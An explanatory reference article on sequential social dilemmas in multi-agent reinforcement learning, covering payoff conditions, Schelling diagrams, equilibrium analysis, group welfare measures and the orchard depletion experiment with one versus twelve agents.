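# Sequential social dilemmas and emergent conflict in multi-agent reinforcement learning

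## Social dilemmas, learning agents and four ways to predict a group

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many time steps in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose when everyone does. Shared fisheries and irrigation systems pose the same problem. Since 2017 researchers have built small simulations of these dilemmas to study how agents, programs that learn their behaviour from experience, come to treat one another. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated orchard whose apples grow back only near other apples. A single agent on a smaller map learned to harvest sustainably, but a group of twelve with the same reward for collecting apples learned to strip the orchard bare and kept doing so for several hundred rounds of training.

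Whether anyone could have predicted this from one agent's training objective depends on what the objective contains and what other information the forecaster may use.

### A single learner

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes all of its environment or only the nearby squares, and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and the latest reward is a poor guide to it. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an action that earns a low reward now may lead to a state that brings high rewards later.

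So the agent learns to maximise a sum of rewards over time, the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The long-term value of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy. One can read $\gamma$ as the weight on later rewards, or as the probability that the game continues after each step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one; at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. The default was 0.99 for the orchard agents and for the agents in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the term "sequential social dilemma". Albrecht and colleagues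 insist that the discount factor is part of the objective rather than a setting of the learning algorithm. If they are right, two agents with identical rewards and different discount factors have different objectives.

Both 2017 papers used a learner called a deep Q-network. The network holds an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the return to expect from taking action $a$ after observation $o$, and training keeps nudging that estimate:

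$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\,\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. It equals the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action available next, minus the old estimate. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each correction goes. The agent takes some actions at random, since it cannot learn about actions it never tries, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. In both papers, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over training.

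Such an agent can learn restraint if it values future rewards enough. Suppose an apple is worth 1, and an apple left alone for 50 steps becomes two. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the two later apples are worth $2 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 1.21, so the agent should wait. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth about 0.01, so it should eat the apple now.

### Several learners

With more than one agent the standard model is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions, a partial view of the state and a reward function of its own. A transition function gives the probabilities of the next state. All agents act at once, and agent $i$'s long-term payoff from the starting state $s_0$ is

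$$V_i(\vec{\pi}, s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\vec{\pi}}\bigl[\,r_i(s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)\,\bigr]$$

where $\vec{\pi}$ lists the policies of all $N$ agents. This is the single agent's return with more arguments in it: the reward and the next state now depend on what everybody does. Researchers have kept the definition; *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) uses practically the same one.

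The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning. Each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards. It treats its co-players, the word that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prefer to "opponents" wherever cooperation is possible, as part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues write out what that means. From agent $i$'s side, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after its own action $a_i$ is

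$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) \propto \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. The co-players' policies $\pi_j$ sit inside the agent's environment. If those policies stayed fixed, agent $i$ would face an ordinary single-agent problem. They don't, because the co-players are learning too, and so the same action in the same state leads to different results in different weeks of training. The technical word for this is non-stationarity.

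In the earlier example, one apple becomes two after 50 steps. If a co-player will take one of the two, waiting is worth about 0.6, while eating at once is still worth 1. The reward per apple and the discount factor are the same as before, but whether waiting is better now depends on the co-player's policy, which may change over time.

Non-stationarity also removes most of the mathematical guarantees that learning will converge. Albrecht and colleagues list convergence results that hold only in restricted settings, some of them only for two agents with two actions each. Engineers who want a dependable system consider this a defect, but Leibo and colleagues considered it "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to describe what self-interested learners do to one another, and real populations face the same thing. They conceded that independent learners have limited rationality, because the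 agents never reason about how the others are learning.

### Greed, fear and three small games

Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, describe social dilemmas as situations of interdependent choice where individually rational choices can lead to socially poor outcomes. In the smallest version, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and there are four possible payoffs. R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate. P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

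Leibo and colleagues take their test for a dilemma from Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas*. The payoffs must satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a motive to defect. When T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, which is called greed. When P > S, a player who expects defection does better by defecting too, which is called fear. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs and imply no emotion, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the conditions separately for each agent when agents differ in strength or position.

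Leibo and colleagues illustrate the conditions with three classic games. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| Game | Both cooperate | Row cooperates, column defects | Row defects, column cooperates | Both defect | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
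| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is better whatever the other player does. In Chicken, two drivers are on a collision course. Each wants to stay on course while the other swerves, which is greed, but a driver who is sure the other will stay on course does better to swerve, which yields 1 instead of 0. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Betraying a reliable partner yields 3 instead of 4, so the only reason to defect is doubt about the partner. Convincing each hunter that the other will turn up would therefore solve a Stag Hunt, but the same assurance would make no difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

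Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, because no single move in a game of a thousand steps counts as cooperating. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when the long-term payoffs of its cooperating and defecting policies satisfy the same four conditions.

### Nash equilibrium

Game theorists predict the outcome of such games by looking for a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. If $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, the condition is

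$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i'$$

Albrecht and colleagues give a procedure for checking it that works in long games too. Freeze every policy but one, train that one agent against the frozen rest with an ordinary single-agent algorithm, and see whether it earns more than before. If it does, the original policies were not in equilibrium. Then repeat for each of the others. (With an imperfect learning algorithm, a failure to find an improvement is weaker evidence than a success.)

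The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player 1 when mutual cooperation would give each 3. A stable outcome can therefore be bad for everyone. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability. The Stag Hunt also has three: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each chooses between them with equal probability. In these two games, equilibrium analysis narrows the possibilities but doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

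Repetition makes it even harder to predict behavior from equilibria. According to the folk theorems, in long games between sufficiently far-sighted players, roughly any feasible payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what the others could hold that player down to by punishing. The same game can therefore have both cooperative and ruinous equilibria. Macy and Flache complained that the Nash equilibrium gives no precise prediction for repeated games with mixed motives, and reveals little about how a population moves from one equilibrium to another. However, the folk theorems rely on threats that depend on what happened earlier. The agents in the two 2017 papers acted only on their current observation, so they could not make many of those threats, and the set of equilibria available to them may have been much smaller.

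Learning can also push a group towards one equilibrium regardless of whether it is the best one. Albrecht and colleagues use a Stag Hunt in which mutual defection gives each player 2 instead of 1. Early in training, agents act more or less at random. Against a random partner, stag is worth 2 on average and hare 2.5, so independent learners drift towards hare. As each agent chooses hare more often, stag becomes worth less to its partner. Their textbook also reports a result from Wunder, Littman and Babes about an idealised form of independent Q-learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners' strategies can cycle chaotically without settling, and the learners can earn more on average than they would at the game's only equilibrium.

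### Commons and public goods

Dilemmas with more than two players mostly come in two forms, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) sorts sequential social dilemmas into these two. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or the orchard, is a stock that anyone can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces for everyone, so players are tempted to take too much. A public good is a benefit open to everyone that exists only if some players contribute to it, so each player is tempted to free-ride, that is, to let the others contribute.

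In the economic argument about common pools, as Perolat and colleagues state it, a player keeps the whole gain from taking one more unit but bears only part of the damage to the stock. The player goes on taking as long as that part is smaller than the gain. For example, an extra apple might be worth 1 to the agent that picks it and reduce the orchard's future growth by 5 apples. If twelve agents split that loss evenly, each bears about 0.42, so each of them picks. A lone agent bears all 5 and leaves the apple. One far-sighted agent among the twelve can't save the orchard by holding back, because the others will take what it leaves.

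People do not always behave as this argument predicts. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, Ostrom reports that participants in laboratory experiments overharvested when they were isolated and anonymous. When they could talk, even with no way to enforce promises, they overharvested less and earned more, contrary to the game-theoretic prediction.

### Four kinds of prediction

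The following scale sorts group outcomes by the least a forecaster would have needed to predict them. The scale is this reference's own and is not standard in the literature.

1. The reward function alone. If apples earn reward, agents will probably learn to collect apples.
2. A solo baseline. Train one agent by itself in the same environment with the same reward, and expect the group to behave like several of it.
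3. Equilibrium analysis of the reward and the environment together. The forecaster also knows how apples regrow, how many agents there are and what they can do to one another, and works out which combinations of policies would be stable.
4. Training the group. No cheaper method gives the answer.

The reward function is a weak basis for predicting a group's behavior, mainly because it contains so little information about the other agents. In the formal definition, an agent's reward depends on every agent's action, but the reward function doesn't determine the policies that choose those actions. In practice, it often leaves out the other agents entirely, as in "one point per apple", which is the same rule for one agent or twelve.

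A solo baseline adds the environment but not the other agents. It mispredicted the group's behavior in the orchard, where the lone agent harvested sustainably but the twelve agents went through a long period of stripping the trees. The baseline is still useful because it shows whether the agent can learn the task at all. But comparing it with the group isolates the effect of the number of agents only if nothing else changes, and Perolat and colleagues ran their lone agent on a smaller map.

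Equilibrium analysis and training are harder to separate than the list suggests. Researchers can work out the equilibria of a small matrix game on paper. For a game with moving agents and regrowing apples, Perolat and colleagues hold that the standard tools of game theory no longer yield predictions, and researchers usually estimate the payoffs by playing trained policies against each other. If those policies came from group training, the equilibrium explains a result researchers have already seen. It counts as a prediction from equilibrium analysis only if the forecaster could have written it down before the group began training.

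## Checking that a game is a social dilemma and choosing what to measure

A game can look like a social dilemma without being one. In a game where agents harvest apples, for example, greedy harvesting doesn't hurt the group if apples regrow almost at once, and restraint doesn't help it if they hardly regrow at all. Either way, the individual's interest doesn't conflict with the group's. Researchers therefore test a game's payoffs after building it. They also need to measure outcomes for the whole group, because one agent's reward doesn't show how the group is doing.

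### The two-player definition

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as three things together: a Markov game, a set of policies $\Pi^C$ that count as cooperating, and a separate set $\Pi^D$ that count as defecting. Take one policy from each set, $\pi^C$ and $\pi^D$, and a starting state $s$. The four payoffs of the matrix game then become long-term returns:

$$R(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C}(s) \qquad S(s) = V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D}(s)$$
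$$T(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C}(s) \qquad P(s) = V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}(s)$$

Here $V_1$ is player 1's expected discounted return, and the superscripts give player 1's policy and then player 2's. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least some states, these four numbers satisfy the four conditions that make a matrix game a social dilemma. The two sets of policies are part of this definition, so a researcher has to choose them before checking whether a game is a dilemma.

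To choose them, the experimenter picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold cooperate and policies above the upper one defect. Policies in between belong to neither set. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train pairs of agents under different conditions, for example with plentiful and with scarce apples, to get policies that behave differently.
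2. Sort the policies into cooperators and defectors by the thresholds.
3. Draw a cooperator and a defector for each player, and play all four pairings in the game under test.
4. Enter the returns in a two-by-two table, and repeat with new draws until the averages settle. This table is the empirical payoff matrix.
5. Check the four conditions, and compute greed (T − R) and fear (P − S).

At step 2, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the conditions in which the agents had trained instead of measuring each policy against a threshold. This shortcut is reasonable if the conditions reliably produce the expected behaviour, but it can misclassify an unusually peaceful policy as defecting.

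An experimenter should also state whether the payoff matrix contains discounted returns, as in the definition, or undiscounted totals for an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 500 counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. A game in which defection ruins the second half of the episode could therefore meet the conditions for a social dilemma when measured by totals but not when measured by discounted returns.

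### More than two players

With five players and two options each, the payoff matrix has 32 cells with five payoffs in each. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaced the matrix with a Schelling diagram, a type of plot that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. The diagram treats the players as interchangeable, so only the number of cooperators matters.

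Let $R_c(k)$ be the average return of a cooperator when $k$ of the other players cooperate, and $R_d(k)$ the average return of a defector in the same situation. A game with $N$ players is a sequential social dilemma if:

1. $R_c(N-1) > R_d(0)$. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R_c(N-1) > R_c(0)$. Mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
3. $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$ for small $k$, which is fear, or for large $k$, which is greed, or both.

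(Anyone who implements this from the paper should watch the counting. The main text counts all cooperators, which makes $R_c(0)$ the payoff of a cooperator in a group that has none. The appendix counts only the others, as the formulas here do.)

Hughes and colleagues call such a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is also the best choice over any sufficiently short stretch of time.

For two players, these conditions are the same as those of Leibo and colleagues, but without the requirement that 2R > T + S. Payoffs of R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 8 therefore pass the many-player test, even though two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 4 each, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

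A Schelling diagram plots $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ as two curves over $k$. Wherever the defector's curve is higher, a player who expects $k$ others to cooperate does better by defecting. A higher defector's curve at the left end means fear, and at the right end it means greed. A group with $m$ cooperators is in equilibrium, within this two-policy game, if nobody gains by switching:

$$R_c(m-1) \ge R_d(m-1) \quad \text{and} \quad R_d(m) \ge R_c(m)$$

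The first inequality applies to the cooperators, each of whom has $m-1$ cooperating co-players. The second applies to the defectors, each of whom has $m$. Only the second applies if nobody cooperates, and only the first applies if everybody cooperates.

The numbers in this five-player example are invented.

| Other players cooperating ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's return | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
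| Defector's return | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Better choice | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Mutual cooperation yields 11 each, compared with 1 for mutual defection and 3 for a lone cooperator, so the first two conditions hold. A defector earns more than a cooperator on the right side of the table and less on the left, so the game has greed without fear. The equilibrium has two cooperators. Each of them earns 5 and would get 4 by defecting, while each of the three defectors earns 8 and would get 7 by cooperating. The diagram doesn't determine which two players cooperate.

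The group's total return follows from the same numbers. With two cooperators it is 2 × 5 + 3 × 8 = 34.

| Cooperators in the group ($m$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 5 | 19 | 34 | 45 | 51 | 55 |

So self-interested players end up well above the group's worst outcome but 21 short of its best. If a player who defects when everyone else defects earned 4 instead of 1, the game would also have fear, and mutual defection would become a second equilibrium.

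### Stricter and different definitions

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a game to be a social dilemma. The group's total return must rise whenever any one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. Each agent must have at least one situation in which defecting gives it a higher return than cooperating. Finally, every agent must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

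The first condition makes this definition stricter. For two players it amounts to 2R > T + S > 2P, which restores the condition on taking turns (2R > T + S) and adds the requirement that T + S > 2P. The second condition is looser than its counterpart in Hughes and colleagues, because the temptation to defect may occur at any number of cooperators, not only at the ends of the diagram.

The example above satisfies all three. If the return of a defector among four cooperators rises from 15 to 20, the total with four cooperators becomes 56, more than the 55 with five, so the game fails the stricter test but still passes the test of Hughes and colleagues. The Stag Hunt in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, in which mutual defection gives each player 2, also fails the stricter test, because the total is 4 when both defect and 3 when one cooperates. The test seems too strict for some purposes.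 A project that needs several contributors before it yields anything will usually fail the test, because the first contributor lowers the total, yet most people would call it a social dilemma.

Still, the stricter test revealed a design error in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 split among everyone else. Willis and colleagues found that the total return was highest with one defector, and that agents generally earned more by using the cooperative policy, even though the rewards resemble those of a public good problem.

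This happened because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour appear, so an agent that eats green mushrooms gains later, when its co-players eat the new ones. Both the "cooperators" and the "defectors" had trained on purely individual reward. The cooperators had trained with a gradually growing number of co-players. The defectors had not, and they never discovered the strategy that would have earned them the most reward. The game mostly lacks the conflict of interest that someone would predict from the list of rewards alone.

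Another approach does without the labels. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, use the price of anarchy, the best possible total return divided by the total return in the worst Nash equilibrium:

$$\mathcal{P}_a = \frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{\min_{\pi \in \text{Nash}} W(\pi)}$$

where $W$ is the sum of all players' expected returns. They count a game as a social dilemma if the ratio exceeds 1. In the invented example it is 55/34, or about 1.6, if one ignores equilibria in which players randomise. The obvious difficulty is that both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium range over all policies. In a complex game nobody can compute either, so researchers estimate them from whatever their learning algorithms find.

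### How the check can mislead

The experimenter chooses the thresholds that separate cooperating policies from defecting ones. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) describes a two-player Civilization Game in which a policy counts as cooperating if it makes fewer than 5 invasions per hundred moves and as defecting if it makes more than 15. Ordinary Q-learning produced defecting policies, and HQ-learning produced cooperating ones. About two-thirds of 15 runs produced a Stag Hunt, so the type of dilemma varied between runs of the same procedure, which a single matrix without repeats would not have shown.

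The analysis also uses two groups of policies in place of all possible policies. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating games by simulation, calls the result a restricted game. An equilibrium found with only "always harvest" and "always hold back" may no longer hold once an agent can use a policy that holds back only near agents that do the same. The survey's remedy is to add strategies step by step, which brings the restricted game closer to the full one. The equilibrium check that Albrecht and colleagues describe can supply these strategies, since any policy that beats the frozen group can be added to the set.

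In *InvestESG* (2024), Hou, Yuan and colleagues introduced a climate simulation in which companies choose how much capital to spend on reducing emissions, investors choose which companies to fund, and climate disasters destroy capital over a hundred simulated years. They drew a Schelling diagram from two hand-written policies, one that spends 0.5% of capital on reducing emissions every year and one that spends nothing. With profit-driven investors, spending nothing always earned the individual company more, and average payoffs rose with the number of companies that spent. Their conclusion that the game was a social dilemma depended on comparing these two policies.

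Duque and colleagues trained agents in the same simulation and estimated a price of anarchy close to 1. Even investors who cared almost exclusively about a company's environmental score did not change the outcome. Differences appeared only after the team made spending on cutting emissions 70 times as effective. Hou and colleagues fixed the random seed for climate events during training and Duque and colleagues did not, which may explain part of the disagreement.

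A solo baseline helps to interpret the second result. Duque and colleagues also trained one company with one investor, so that no other company could free-ride on its spending. It began to spend substantially only when spending was about 30 times as effective as in the default. At the default setting, then, the companies' failure to spend is no evidence of free-riding, because a company with nobody to free-ride on didn't spend either. (A learning algorithm that misses a small, delayed benefit would produce the same result.)

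One advantage of the diagram from hand-written policies is that it needs no training, so researchers can use equilibrium analysis to predict behavior before they train any agents. Hou and colleagues predicted from their diagrams that companies would turn to greenwashing, cheap spending that improves a company's environmental score without reducing emissions, once the game allowed it. The prediction failed. Companies with a hard-coded greenwashing policy did attract investors, but trained companies did not greenwash much.

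Some researchers enforce cooperation by altering the environment. In their apple-harvesting game, Hughes and colleagues stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In their public good game, they removed some agents' ability to do the shared work and gave the others a small group reward. They write that the resulting diagrams "prove" that both games are social dilemmas. The diagrams show the rewards agents would get from restraint and free-riding, but not that an agent in the unaltered game could learn the restrained policy, since the cooperators in the harvesting game had no way to defect.

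The result of this check can also depend on how the cooperators are produced. Willis and colleagues found that defecting always earned more reward in their version of the harvesting game, whereas Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, found that cooperating earned more if everyone else cooperated. *SocialJax* trained its cooperators on the group's total reward and used its own implementation of the game, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

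The results also depend on when in training researchers sample the policies. Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for agents that tag their rivals and agents that don't. After 500 episodes of training, each agent that gave up tagging lowered the returns of taggers and non-taggers alike. After 3,000 episodes, when there were already more than five non-taggers, adding another raised the taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. By then, tagging was the better choice for an agent at every point on the diagram, but the group's total return was highest with seven non-taggers, not when every agent gave up tagging. By the standard of Willis and colleagues, non-tagging therefore does not qualify as "cooperation", even though it sounds peaceful.

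Even a sound matrix may not predict what agents learn. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), Yasir, Howes and colleagues built eight variants of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Catching the stag together gave each agent a reward of 25, eating a plant gave 2, and meeting the stag alone gave −1. The variants differed only in whether the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement were fixed or random. In five variants, the agents learned strategies that included hunting together. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always settled on eating plants.

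Yasir and colleagues describe this as convergence to the safer equilibrium. But on the stated payoffs, hunting is better whenever the partner hunts more than about 12% of the time, so the matrix alone gives little reason to expect agents to settle on plants. In the matrix, an agent can simply choose to hunt, whereas these agents had to learn to catch a moving animal together.

### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

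Once a game has passed the check, the experimenter needs to describe what a group does in it, and Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures for this. Let $r_t^i$ be agent $i$'s reward at step $t$ of an episode of $T$ steps, and let $R^i$ be the agent's total reward over the episode. These totals are undiscounted, so they can show late losses that barely count in the agents' own discounted objective.

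**Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^N R^i}{T}\right]$$

Perolat and colleagues describe this as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps. The value tends to grow with the number of agents, so a comparison between one agent and twelve should also include the return per agent.

**Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

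$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} |R^i - R^j|}{N \sum_{i} R^i}$$

The sum in the numerator counts each pair of agents once. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and falls to its minimum, $1/N$, if one agent takes everything. A score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible for two agents but well above the minimum of $1/12$ for twelve.

**Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect rewards:

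$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}[\,t \mid r_t^i > 0\,]$$

A steady harvest scores about half the length of the episode, and a group that strips the orchard early scores less.

**Peace** is the average number of agents in play, that is, not serving a time-out after a rival's hit:

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{T}$$

where $D$ is the number of steps that all agents together spend in time-outs during an episode. Shots that miss don't affect it.

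Suppose three agents play for ten steps (again with invented numbers). Agent A picks one apple at each of steps 1 to 6. Agent B picks one at steps 2, 4 and 6. Agent C is in a time-out from step 3 to step 7 and picks one apple at step 9.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | (6 + 3 + 1) / 10 | 1 apple per step |
| Equality | 1 − (3 + 5 + 2) / (3 × 10) | 0.67 |
| Sustainability | (3.5 + 4 + 9) / 3 | step 5.5 |
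| Peace | 3 − 5 / 10 | 2.5 of 3 agents |

The sustainability score is the same as for a steady harvest, even though the agents had picked nine of the ten apples by step 6. The formula gives each agent equal weight, so C's single late apple counts as much as A's six. Averaging the time over apples instead gives 4.2. An agent that never earns a reward has no average time, so the experimenter must decide how to handle that case.

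The equality formula assumes that each agent's total return is positive. Hughes and colleagues let agents fine each other 50 points at a time, which can push returns below zero, and for two agents with returns of 10 and −8 the formula gives −3.5. The formula can also mislead when agents have different opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If that prisoner defects against a cooperator, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three, so raw payoffs make the exploiter look like the victim. *Fairness over Equality* instead measures where each agent's payoff falls between that agent's own worst and best possible payoffs.

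The labels on these measures also need checking. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model agents that share a resource and labels the result "inequality", although a higher value means a more equal group. In Hughes and colleagues' paper, $P$ stands for contributions to the public good rather than peace, because their agents fine each other and have no time-outs.

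Many researchers also count the behaviour that matters in their game. These counts can be ambiguous. For example, Guo and colleagues use the number of apples left on the map as a sign of restraint, but note that agents that pick no apples also score highly on this measure.

### Why one agent's reward curve is not enough

With a single learner, a rising reward curve shows that the agent is getting better at its task. In a group, an agent's reward can rise because the group's total grew or because the agent took a larger share, and its reward curve doesn't show which. Suppose an agent's return rises from 10 to 12. The group's total may have grown from 40 to 48 while the agent kept a quarter of it, in which case everybody could be better off. Or the total may have fallen from 40 to 24 while the agent's share doubled, in which case the other agents' combined return fell from 30 to 12.

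A falling reward curve is just as hard to interpret. The agent may have become worse at finding apples, or all the agents may have become so good at it that few apples are left. Perolat and colleagues saw the second case in their apple-harvesting game, where returns fell as the agents became more competent. They concluded that tracking individual rewards was not enough to describe the state of the system.

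Adding up everyone's rewards avoids confusing an agent's share with the group's total, but the sum hides how the rewards are distributed and when they are collected. Three agents with 10 apples each have the same sum as three agents with 30, 0 and 0. A group that harvests throughout the episode can also have the same sum as a group that takes everything in the first hundred steps. Perolat and colleagues hold that no single number can adequately track such a system. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* nevertheless combines five measures into one score, weighting each of the three sustainability measures twice as heavily as total gain or equality. Two groups can reach the same score in very different ways, so the five measures have to appear next to it.

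A solo baseline has none of these problems, because one agent's return is the group's return. The reward curve is therefore an adequate record of the baseline but not of the group, and comparing the two requires at least the total return and its timing for both.

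## Testing for resource depletion by adding agents

The most direct test for a tragedy of the commons is to add agents while keeping the reward and the rules fixed, and see whether the resource lasts. If one agent harvests sustainably and a group with the same reward does not, the reward alone can't explain the depletion.

### The commons game

Perolat and colleagues built their orchard as a grid of squares. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Apples are the only source of reward.

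The probability that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. The average waits below follow from these probabilities, assuming the number of nearby apples stays the same.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

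Picking an apple can therefore slow regrowth on every empty spot around it. If the last apple in an area is picked, nothing grows there until the orchard resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

The beam is an agent's only direct weapon against a rival. A hit, or tag, removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses any reward from the hit itself, but the target misses the chance to pick apples and the shooter spends time chasing and aiming. In the experiments with people that inspired the game, participants could instead pay to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues considered removal more realistic, because it has an effect inside the game and not only on the scores. (Their paper gives the beam's length as both 10 and 20 squares, and the episode's length as both 1,000 and 1,100 steps, so an exact replication involves some guesswork.)

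### One agent and twelve agents

For the solo baseline, Perolat and colleagues used a small map on which an agent moving at random sometimes ate every apple, so depletion was possible. The trained agent avoided it. Its returns rose during training and it learned a near-optimal route around the map, as one would expect from a far-sighted learner with no rivals.

Perolat and colleagues used a small map for the solo baseline because they had designed the large map so that one agent could not deplete it alone. A solo baseline on the large map would have looked sustainable whatever the agent had learned. The drawback is that the map changed along with the number of agents.

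The twelve agents on the large map went through three phases:

- **Naivety, up to about episode 900.** The agents began by wandering at random and picking whatever apples they came across. The orchard stayed full, and the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever be. The agents gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They also stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit yet.
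- **Tragedy, from about episode 900 to 1,500.** The agents were now so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, the orchard was bare about halfway through each episode, and the trained agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they were acting at random.
- **Maturity, from about episode 1,500.** The agents began to tag one another. The harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level.

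One could predict from the reward function alone that the agents would get better at collecting apples, and this skill led them to empty the orchard. A forecast based on the solo baseline would have been wrong, but one could correctly predict depletion using equilibrium reasoning, as in the economic argument about common pools that opens Perolat and colleagues' paper. We can't tell from that argument how many agents it takes to ruin this orchard, or how long they need to learn to do it. For the first 900 episodes the agents had the same motive to over-harvest but lacked the skill, so a researcher who stopped training at episode 800 would have reported that the group was sustainable.

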